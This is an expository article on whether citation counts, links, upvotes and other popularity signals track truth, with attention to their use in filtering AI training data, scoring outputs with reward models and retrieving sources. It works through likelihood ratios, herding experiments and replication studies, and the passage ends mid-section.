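# Citation counts and popularity signals as proxies for reliability in AI training and retrieval

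## What popularity signals are and where AI systems use them

A popularity signal is any count of the attention or endorsement a source receives, such as citations to a scientific paper, links to a web page, votes on a post or followers of an account. It is hard to measure how likely a source's claims are to be true, so people who build AI systems use these counts, which are easy to measure, as a proxy.

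AI developers use popularity signals because there is too much text for people to check by hand. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free archives of the web, collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). At one minute a page, one person would need about 4,000 years to read that crawl. The scholarly index OpenAlex (2026) covers 477 million works. OpenAI faced this problem early, when it collected training text for its language model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that filtering the web by hand would be "exceptionally expensive". They instead used pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, provided the link had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes. This gave them about 8 million documents.

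### What each signal records

Most of these counts go up by one when somebody does something, and the act is often slighter than the total suggests.

| Signal | What raises it | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | An author lists the work among a paper's references | A whole paper |
| Journal impact factor | Authors cite the journal's articles from the previous two years (the factor is an average per article) | A journal |
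| Inbound links | Somebody puts a hyperlink to the page on another page | A page or a web domain |
| Upvotes | A user presses a button under a post | A post or a link |
| GitHub stars | A user of the code-hosting site GitHub bookmarks a project | A software project |
| Clicks | A searcher opens a result, usually having seen only its title and a snippet | A page in a list of results |
| Followers | A user subscribes to an account | A person or an outlet |
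| Repetition | A person or a program publishes the claim again | The claim itself |

None of these acts requires anyone to check the claim. For example, a footnote in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes karma, which is based on votes, as a rough indicator of whether users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

As the last column of the table shows, only repetition applies to an individual claim. The other signals apply to something that contains many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences that contained 667,208 statistical tests. On average, each article's single citation count covers about 15 results. An impact factor is even coarser because every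 article in the journal shares it.

Researchers have studied citations more closely than any other popularity signal. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) point out that evaluation by citation counts assumes the citing author took something from the cited work and used it. They report a survey in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their own citations and found that 54% had little or no influence on the citing author. Authors also cite to fill in background, to persuade readers or to borrow authority, and some cite work they have not read. Other citations are wrong, either because the cited paper does not support the statement or because the reference itself is incorrect. Estimates of the error rate run from 5% to 40%, and most studies put it between 10% and 20%. Citation counts also include citations that criticize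 the paper.

These figures concern influence and accuracy of reference, and they don't settle whether citations track truth. Even an author who needs a background reference in a hurry may cite sound papers more often than unsound ones. Testing this requires a measure of soundness that is independent of citations.

### Reliability and its neighbours

A source's reliability is how likely its claims are to be true, judged by some standard other than its popularity. If popularity were the standard, asking whether popular sources are reliable would be circular. The standard might instead be a replication (a new test of a published claim with new data), a fact-checker's verdict or a corrected calculation.

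People often confuse reliability with impact, importance, relevance and writing quality. Impact is how much a source changes what other people write or do. Importance is how much would follow if its claims were true. Relevance is whether it bears on the question asked, and writing quality is how clear and well made the text is. A source can have all four and still be wrong. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues that described 12 children and suggested a connection between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell. Large studies later found no connection, and the journal retracted the paper (formally withdrew it) in 2010. More than a thousand later papers cite it, many to refute it, and by impact it ranks among the major medical papers of its decade.

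Groups of academics trying to define good research usually settle on rigour, originality and significance, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Citations might indicate scholarly significance, with reservations, but reliability is closest to rigour, which is a different dimension. Dougherty and Horne mention researchers who missed this distinction in a since-retracted paper, inferring that mentoring quality differs by gender because male mentors' students received more citations.

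Writing quality is weakly associated with popularity. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the most-cited tenth of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is easier to read than the least-cited tenth on 12 of 15 measures. The gap is small, about 2 points on a readability scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. Style has a stronger effect on the software that selects training text. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and ran them through FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier that scores web pages for educational value. For about 7% of the documents, the reformatting led the classifier to accept text it would otherwise have rejected, although a change of layout and tone doesn't make a claim more likely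 to be true.

The word "quality" causes much of the confusion, because in papers about training data it rarely has anything to do with truth. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) is unusually explicit in defining quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for training. That prediction is itself a proxy for the trained model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

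### One document's way through an AI system

Suppose a small clinic publishes a web page claiming that a certain herbal tea shortens colds by two days. There are six stages between that page and a chatbot's answer about colds, and a popularity signal can influence each one.

A web crawler is a program that downloads pages, and the number and position of a site's inbound links help determine whether it visits that site at all. Common Crawl's crawler uses two link-based scores for this, as Burns (2026) explains in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*. One is PageRank, which ranks a page by the pages linking to it, weighted by their own scores. The other is harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines it as the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the distance in links, so a site one link away adds 1 to the score and a site four links away adds a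 quarter. The choice of which sites to crawl affects many language models. Burns cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report which found that 64% of 47 models had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. He also relays an argument, popular among search marketers, that well-linked sites get more visits from the crawler and therefore more weight in training. That may be partly right, but dataset builders routinely remove duplicate pages, so repeat visits to an unchanged page should count for little.

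Upvotes can also indirectly affect the quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the training collection. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text, then kept the top 10% of documents by its score. The examples of good text were a set of instructions with answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page that nobody has voted on is therefore judged by how closely its wording resembles these examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the classifier for its own dataset, so the Reddit votes influenced that dataset too. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, instead used a language model to grade sample pages on criteria that included factual accuracy and the use of credible sources, then trained a classifier on the grades.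 This is an attempt to assess reliability, though it is limited to what a model can tell from reading the page.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from the whole collection, and the popularity signal is how often a claim is repeated. If forty sites repeat the claim about the tea, the model is trained to predict it forty times. Removing duplicates helps with verbatim copies, but much less with articles that reword the same press release.

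Developers then train the model further on judgements about which of two outputs is better, and votes or citation counts can supply those judgements. They usually use a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs, and its scores guide the first model's training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with the more-cited paper labelled as the preferred one. Tong and colleagues define what they measure as potential impact and do not claim that the preferred paper is more likely to be correct.

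The remaining stages happen when someone asks a question. In retrieval, the system searches for documents, ranks them, sometimes using links, clicks or citation counts, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Burns cites preliminary figures from a marketing agency, in which the first-ranked page on Google has a 46–48% chance of appearing as a source in an AI answer, compared with 19–20% for the tenth. Popularity may not be the cause, because a page that fits the question well should both rank higher on Google and be more likely to appear as a source.

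Last, the model writes the answer. If the retrieved documents disagree, a source's follower count or the number of times a claim appears can influence that answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. All 13 tended to choose the facts from newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The models also preferred a government source to a social media user, but showing them the user's version twice reversed that preference, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. The models had to pick one of two answers without reasoning first, so a system that reasons at length about its sources might do better.

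### The likelihood ratio

To judge any of these signals, one needs to know how often it occurs among true claims and how often among false ones. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the claim is true) ÷ P(signal, if the claim is false)

The signal is evidence for the claim if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the signal carries no information about the claim, however large the count. The odds that the claim is true after seeing the signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

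In an example with invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 published findings are true and 500 are false. If 30% of the true findings and 25% of the false ones are highly cited, the highly cited group contains 150 true and 125 false findings. Knowing that a finding is highly cited therefore raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 150/275, or about 55%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which turns even odds into odds of 1.2 to 1.

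If the two percentages are reversed, so that 25% of true findings and 30% of false ones are highly cited, the ratio drops to 0.83 and the probability that a highly cited finding is true drops to 125/275, about 0.45. High citation is then weak evidence that a finding is false. Both cases produce 275 highly cited findings, so a reader who looked only at that group couldn't tell from the citation counts which case applied.

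Even in the first, favourable version, a developer who kept only the highly cited findings would raise the share of true ones only from 50% to 55%, and would discard 350 of the 500 true findings. In a field where one finding in ten is true, the same ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability that a highly cited finding is true from 10% to just under 12%. Raising it from 50% to 90% would take a ratio of 9, which would mean that about 3% of false findings are highly cited, compared with 30% of true ones.

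Dougherty and Horne use the Bayes factor, which is closely related to the likelihood ratio and compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. They treat values between one third and 3 as uninformative, and 1.2 is well inside that range.

OpenAI used a quality filter to select web text for GPT-3. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports the filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples of that size, a gap of a little over two percentage points in the share of articles passing any cut-off would have been significant. At any cut-off that a fair share of the articles passes, the two groups therefore pass at similar rates, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The comparison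 is somewhat imprecise because the ratings apply to whole outlets rather than single articles, but that probably isn't enough to hide a useful test of truth.

Weak signals can add up if they are independent of one another, both among true claims and among false ones. Ten such signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together take a claim from even odds to a probability of about 86%. But if people star a project because it already has stars, or link to a page because it came first in the search results, the later counts largely repeat the earlier ones, and the ten signals may be worth little more than one.

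## When a count carries information about truth

The best case for counting comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct answer, and the judges are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the group grows.

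Take 11 judges who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(correct majority) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. With 101 such judges, the probability of a correct majority rises to about 98%. If p is 0.4 instead, adding judges lowers this probability, from about 25% with 11 judges to about 2% with 101.

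The margin determines how strong the evidence from such a vote is. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a vote for an answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a vote against it cancels one vote for it. An 8–3 majority therefore has a ratio of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, while a 100–99 majority has a ratio of 1.5, the same as a single vote.

Copying breaks the independence condition. The usual measure of the loss is the effective number of independent votes:

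effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between any two of them. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. For 100 votes with a correlation of 0.2, the result is 100/20.8, or about five. Collecting 10,000 votes barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Five independent judges with p = 0.6 reach a correct majority only about 68% of the time.

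Even that can overstate the information in a count. Suppose 100 judges each copy one leader with probability 0.45 and otherwise decide for themselves. Everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when deciding alone. The correlation between two judges is 0.45², again about 0.2. About 78% of the judges vote correctly when the leader is right, but only about 33% do when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore almost always sides with the leader and is right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

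### Links as votes

Google has described a link from one page to another as a vote for the second page. Masterton, Olsson and Angere (2016), in *Linking as voting*, tried to turn this comparison into a theorem like Condorcet's. In their model, each page has an importance between 0 and 1, and the more important a page is, the more likely any other page is to link to it. Links form independently of one another. As the web grows, the law of large numbers implies that the share of pages linking to a given page approaches a value that depends only on its importance, so ranking by links comes to match ranking by importance. They proved this for both simple link counts and PageRank. They also proved it for link counts in a version of the model where the owners of important pages choose their links well and the owners of unimportant ones link more or less at random.

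How reliably link counts identify the better page depends on the size of the web. Suppose a better page attracts a link from 3 in 10,000 other pages and a worse one from 2 in 10,000. On a web of 10,000 pages, the expected counts are about three and two, and the worse page will have at least as many links as the better one about 41% of the time. On a web of 10 million pages, the expected counts are 3,000 and 2,000, and chance will almost never reverse the order.

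The proof works for any property that attracts links, however, so a high link count doesn't necessarily mean that a page is accurate. If people link to pages because they are funny, link counts on a large enough web will rank pages by how funny they are. Citation counts have the same problem, since people cite papers for many reasons besides believing them.

If links are votes, nobody can vote against a page, and even a critic's link counts in its favour. *Linking as voting* raises, in a note, the question of whether a missing link should count as a vote against or as an abstention. The answer matters because a link count shows only the votes for a page, not how far they exceed the votes against. If a million people see a page and 1% of them link to it, it gets 10,000 links, twice as many as a page that 10,000 people see and half of them link to.

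The proofs also require people to link independently, and people often find pages through search engines that already rank by links. Masterton and Olsson (2017), in *From Impact to Importance*, took up this difficulty by comparing the voting model with an older one by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. In the older model, the probability that a new page links to an existing page equals that page's share of all existing links. This naturally produces the pattern found on the real web, where a few pages hold very many links and most hold hardly any. But importance plays no part in it, so the links it generates can't be votes for important pages. The voting model can produce the same pattern only if importance happens to have the right distribution, which Masterton and Olsson considered ad hoc. They concluded that no fully satisfactory justification of link ranking yet existed,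 and proposed combining the two models:

P(link) = μ × (probability based on importance) + (1 − μ) × (share of existing links)

The weight μ, between 0 and 1, sets how far importance attracts links. The later paper *PageRank's Ability to Track Webpage Quality* (2018) simulates webs in which a mixture of importance and quality attracts links. In some of them, link counts had a realistic distribution and PageRank still tracked quality, which the paper calls a "partial vindication". The simulations show that this is possible, but they don't establish the value of μ on the real web, and the quality that attracts links may be something other than truth.

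### What another believer adds

Philosophers have met the same problem when asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that siding with the larger camp is often unjustified. Suppose an expert X believes a claim, and we then learn that Y believes it too. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is a product of two factors:

[P(X believes it, if true) ÷ P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

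If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence beyond X's. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A guru's blind disciple is the extreme case, but the same holds for someone who goes along with X 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true.

This condition is weaker than Condorcet's, and it suits science better because nearly all scientists read each other's work. Y can learn of the claim from X and still add evidence by checking X's reasoning and catching some of the errors. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

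In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that disciples choose their guru. If people choose reliable gurus more often than unreliable ones, a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even though no follower has examined the claim at hand. That evidence is weaker if people joined because the following was already large. The philosopher Barnett offers a test that covers such cases. If one could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one person's.

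### How early luck persists

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, modeled the idea mathematically and called it cumulative advantage. Researchers find papers through reference lists, so more of them come across a heavily cited paper, and some then cite it. New citations therefore arrive roughly in proportion to existing ones, and a lead that began by chance sustains itself.

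The process resembles drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball for paper A and one blue ball for an equally good paper B. For each new citation, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. Each paper has an equal chance of getting the first citation. If A gets it, A's chance of the next is 2/3, and if A gets that one too, its chance of the third is 3/4. After ten citations, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so there is a 55% chance that one paper has at least eight. If a fair coin toss decided each citation, that chance would be 11%. The paper that gets the first citation has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run.

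Suppose A is sound, B is unsound, and the urn starts with three red balls for A and two blue balls for B. Each citation has a 0.6 probability of going to A if we don't know where the earlier ones went, like the vote of one of Condorcet's judges. But A ends up ahead only about 69% of the time, and increasing the number of citations from a few hundred to a million doesn't improve this. With 101 independent citers, A would be ahead 98% of the time. The correlation between any two citations in this urn is 1/6, so by the formula for effective votes, any number of them is equivalent to at most six independent ones.

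Citation counts are also harder to interpret because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015) modelled networks that grow over time and found that PageRank failed to pick out the most valuable items over a broad range of settings. Their results on real data broadly agreed.

### Experiments with visible counts

Early luck may influence people's choices less than it influences draws from an urn. This is hard to check in ordinary data, because a high count could come from quality or from early popularity that attracted more, and nobody can rerun the history of a field. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to do this for a music chart. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could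 listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads in each world.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds where people saw download counts than among the people who chose without seeing them. The songs that became hits also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them at random in a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best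 songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

That measure concerns taste, so the experiment does not directly test whether popularity tracks truth. A false claim may be easier to detect than a dull song, which would make citations a better signal than downloads. But participants had to listen to a song before downloading it, while an author can cite a paper without opening it.

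Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants, 63% of them 35 or older, and got similar results. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants in the same kind of market, the researchers inverted the true popularity ranking and showed visitors the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, so exceptional quality can overcome a bad start if people keep sampling.

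Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether a single vote can have such an effect. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news discussion site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The arbitrary up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average, while readers tended to correct the down-votes. The effect of the up-votes varied with the topic and with whether the reader was a friend or an enemy of the commenter.

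Chance decided which comments got the extra vote, so quality can't explain the difference. A 25% change in the average is modest compared with the swings in the music market, but it can matter near a cut-off. OpenAI set a threshold of 3 karma for the pages in GPT-2's training data, which is low enough for one early vote to decide whether a page was included.

### Copied references and borrowed authority

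Citations can also be copied from other papers' reference lists. If many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, most of their authors probably copied it. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* examined the 4,300 citations to one renowned paper. It found 196 citations with misprints but only 45 different misprints, so about 151 authors had repeated an existing error. If the 45 who introduced the errors had all read the paper and the other 151 had not, 23% of the 196 would have read it. Some of the 45 may not have read it either, and the final estimate is that about 20% of citers read the original.

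The estimate is rough. An author may read a paper carefully and then copy the reference to save typing, so repeated misprints are better evidence of copying than of not reading. Citations with misprints are also a skewed sample, because the people who make them are less likely to have read the paper than citers in general, as Simkin and Roychowdhury note in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. Other studies give very different figures. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes Broadus's study of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. He counted 23% of the references to the article as copies. Hoerman and Nowicke traced a misquoted passage and found copying in six cases out of seven. The true share is uncertain, but even the lowest of these figures means that a citation count overstates the number of people who looked at a paper and decided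 to cite it.

Citations can also make a claim look established when the evidence is poor. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected the English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that addressed the claim, and found 242 papers connected by 675 citations about it.

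He compared ten papers that reported experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in all. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

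The claim spread mostly through papers that had no data on it. Greenberg traced the chains of citations from paper to paper and found that 95% of them passed through four review articles by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Authors didn't cite the critical data, and nobody rebutted them. Several papers stated as fact that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, but cited papers that had only suggested it. Of 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that didn't mention the timing.

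Greenberg then simulated a network in which every author who cited supportive data also cited the critical data available at the time. A link-based score, like those search engines use, now ranked five of the six critical papers as authorities. The scoring method was the same in both networks, so the difference came entirely from what authors cited.

Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, but sorting citations into supportive and critical ones still involved judgement. Because the study covers only one claim, it shows that citations can build authority in this way but not how often they do. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar case in research on surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, where supporters of the operation cited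 one another heavily while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) examines two more cases, both popular figures about irrigation, using network analysis. The larger network contains 2,926 documents.

### When to trust a count

A count of endorsements is evidence for a claim if people would have been less likely to endorse the claim had it been false. This requires at least some of them to have evidence about whether it is true. A programmer who runs the code before voting for an answer has such evidence, unlike one who votes because the answer is clearly written.

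The endorsers also need to be somewhat independent of one another, either by reaching the claim separately or by checking it before they pass it on. Votes are more independent when people cast them before they can see the total, and a ranking that sends new readers to the leading items makes independence harder to achieve.

A large count means little unless we also know how many people saw the claim and rejected it or declined to endorse it. Comparing papers of the same age and field removes some of the differences in exposure, but it doesn't reveal silent disagreement. The count also has to be for the claim in question, because a paper can be cited for its method while one of its findings is wrong.

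When these conditions fail, it sometimes helps to count something else, such as the laboratories that produced the data. Greenberg's network has 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones, but the four supportive data papers came from one laboratory. Three other laboratories had published data that weakened the claim, and the first laboratory had published two more critical papers.

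## Citation counts and whether findings replicate

Greenberg traced the citations behind a single doubtful claim. To find out whether citation counts mislead in general, researchers need many published findings and a test of each one that doesn't depend on citations. Replication projects, in which large teams repeat many published studies, provide such tests. Other researchers can then compare the citation counts of papers that passed with those of papers that failed.

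### Eighty papers from three projects

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) is the best-known comparison of citation counts between papers that replicated and papers that didn't. It covers 80 papers from three projects that repeated experiments published in leading journals. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a P value of 0.05 or lower, meaning that a result this strong would appear at most 5% of the time if there were no effect. Half of the papers did not replicate by this standard.

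| Where the original papers appeared | Papers | Replicated | Average yearly citations to a recent paper in these journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 38–44 |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 | 6–10 |
| Psychology journals | 41 | 16 | 3–6 |

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019. After they controlled for the replication project each paper came from, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

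Some press reports presented this difference as a ratio. The article's wording is easy to misread, because it describes replicable papers as "cited 153 times less", where "times" means individual citations. The university's press release, UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase, and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021) said that authors cite non-replicable papers "over 150 times more often". That ratio can't be right, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found 20,252 papers citing the 80, about 250 for each. If the failed papers had received 153 times as many citations as the others, the others would have averaged about three. A gap of 153 around an average of 250 puts the failed papers at very roughly 330 citations and the replicated ones at 175, a ratio of just under two. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported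 the figure correctly.

The citation gap barely changed after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked later citations to 34 of the 40 failed papers and found that only 12% of those citations acknowledged the failure or mentioned mixed evidence. The share was 15% for the papers from *Nature* and *Science*, 12% in psychology and 9% in economics. Critical citations therefore can't explain why the failed papers were cited more.

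Weighting each citation by the importance of the citing paper, as PageRank does with links, probably wouldn't have helped much. Papers that cited work that failed to replicate averaged 25.6 citations themselves, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited replicated work, but the difference was not significant. Papers citing replicated work were 6 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal with an impact factor, but among papers in such journals, the average impact factor was about the same for both groups.

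### Larger samples and smaller differences

The 41 psychology papers come from a project that attempted 100 replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included only those for which researchers had also run a betting market on the outcome. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) looked at the whole psychology project and found no difference in yearly citation rates between the papers that replicated and those that failed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's conclusion held when they added the remaining psychology papers to the pooled data, but they agree that the gap within the psychology project alone is small and not significant.

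Dougherty and Horne assembled 190 replications of papers from 27 journals, of which 80 (42%) succeeded. When they used citation counts alone to predict success, the estimated relationship was slightly positive but very uncertain. By that estimate, a paper with ten times as many citations as average would have about a 46% chance of replicating instead of 42%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 58%.

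In a model that also accounted for the journal's impact factor and the number of authors, the same tenfold increase raised the chance to about 56%, with an interval that only just includes no effect. Papers in higher-impact journals replicated less often in this model. So among papers from journals with similar impact factors, the more-cited ones replicated somewhat more often, if anything.

Dougherty and Horne conclude that their data strongly support there being no relation between citations and replication, with a Bayes factor of 13 to 1 in the fuller model. That conclusion is probably too strong. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis allows for, and if that hypothesis allows for enormous effects, the Bayes factor will favor "no effect" even when the true effect is moderate. The interval better shows what the data can rule out, and 190 replications are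 too few to distinguish a modest positive relation from none.

Their larger dataset of 45,144 articles has no replications, but it allows two other checks. The first is whether the reported statistics are consistent. A program recalculated each P value from the other numbers given with it, and 12.6% of the articles contained at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Most of these errors were in the authors' favour, with 8,515 results wrongly reported as significant and 1,589 wrongly reported as not significant. Articles with such an error averaged 52.1 citations, and those without one averaged 46.8.

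The relation between errors and higher citation counts is weaker evidence against citations than it appears, because it disappeared once Dougherty and Horne took account of the number of tests in each article, its year and its area of psychology. An article with 40 tests has more chances to contain an error than an article with five. If it also attracts more citations because it reports more work, the raw comparison will link errors to higher citation counts.

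The other check measured how strongly the data support the reported effects. Across nearly 300,000 significant results, the evidence was about as strong in papers with over 1,000 citations as in papers with ten. The error rate fell from about 4 per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors to a little under 2 in those with the highest, but the evidence for significant results was slightly weaker in high-impact journals. Impact factor explains very little of the variation between papers on either measure.

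### After a failed replication

Citation counts would be more useful if authors stopped citing a finding once it failed to replicate. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers that had failed a replication. They used the papers' citation histories to estimate how many citations each would have received without the failure. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the expected 24.1, and the shortfall grew over time.

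This is compatible with the results from the 80 papers, since a paper can lose 14% of its yearly citations and still be cited more than one that replicated. Total citation counts also hide most of the decline because they can only rise. At these average rates, a paper with 240 citations when it failed to replicate would have about 448 ten years later instead of 481.

The failed replications may not have caused all of the decline in citations. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated, and they note that criticism of older methods or newer studies on the same question could also have reduced citations. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, yearly citations to the failed papers fell by about nine after the replication projects published their results, but citations to the successful papers fell by nearly as much. Some of both declines is probably ordinary ageing, which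 Clark and colleagues modelled in more detail. They also describe two earlier analyses of the 100-study psychology project, by Schafmeister and by von Hippel. In both, citations rose after a successful replication and fell after a failed one, but neither change was close to significant.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the choice of journals. A gap of 16 citations a year would be extraordinary in psychology journals whose papers average three to six. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where 13 papers replicated and eight did not. They found no significant difference between the three projects in how citations related to replication, but with groups this small, a test could easily miss a large difference.

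Pooling papers from different journals can reverse the result. The papers from *Nature* and *Science* replicated more often than those from psychology journals (62% against 39%), and papers in those two journals are cited many times more often. In a pooled sample, a high citation count mostly identifies papers from *Nature* and *Science*, which makes citations look like a sign of reliability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy avoided this by comparing papers within each project. They mention that Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, pooled several projects without this adjustment and found that more-cited papers had slightly stronger replications.

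How researchers choose papers to replicate also matters. The three projects in the 80-paper study took experiments from fixed journals and periods. Dougherty and Horne's 190 replications include some that researchers chose themselves, and they may well have chosen studies that were famous or that they doubted. An obscure paper in such a collection is probably there because somebody doubted it, so the famous papers will look more reliable than they would in a random sample. Nobody has measured the size of this effect here.

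The studies also used different scales. Citation counts are extremely uneven. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations within three years and only 1.3% receive more than 50, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy modelled the average count, which a few very highly cited papers can dominate. If 38 of 40 failed papers had the same counts as the papers that replicated, and the other two had 3,000 more each, the failed papers would average 150 more citations. Dougherty and Horne used logarithms, so going from 50 citations to 100 matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000, and the result depends more on ordinary papers.

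The 80-paper result held up in dozens of alternative models, so it doesn't depend on one calculation. But we can't infer the likelihood ratio for a paper with, say, 60 citations from an average gap of 153 citations. That ratio could be close to 1 even if the few papers with thousands of citations are less reliable than the rest.

### Surprising results as an explanation

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors demand less evidence when a result is interesting. For example, a journal might receive 100 papers, 25 for each combination of solid or shaky and interesting or dull, and reject only the shaky, dull ones. Interesting and dull submissions are equally likely to be solid, but among the 75 published papers, all of the dull ones are solid and only half of the interesting ones are. If authors then cite interesting papers more, papers with more citations will tend to be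 less solid.

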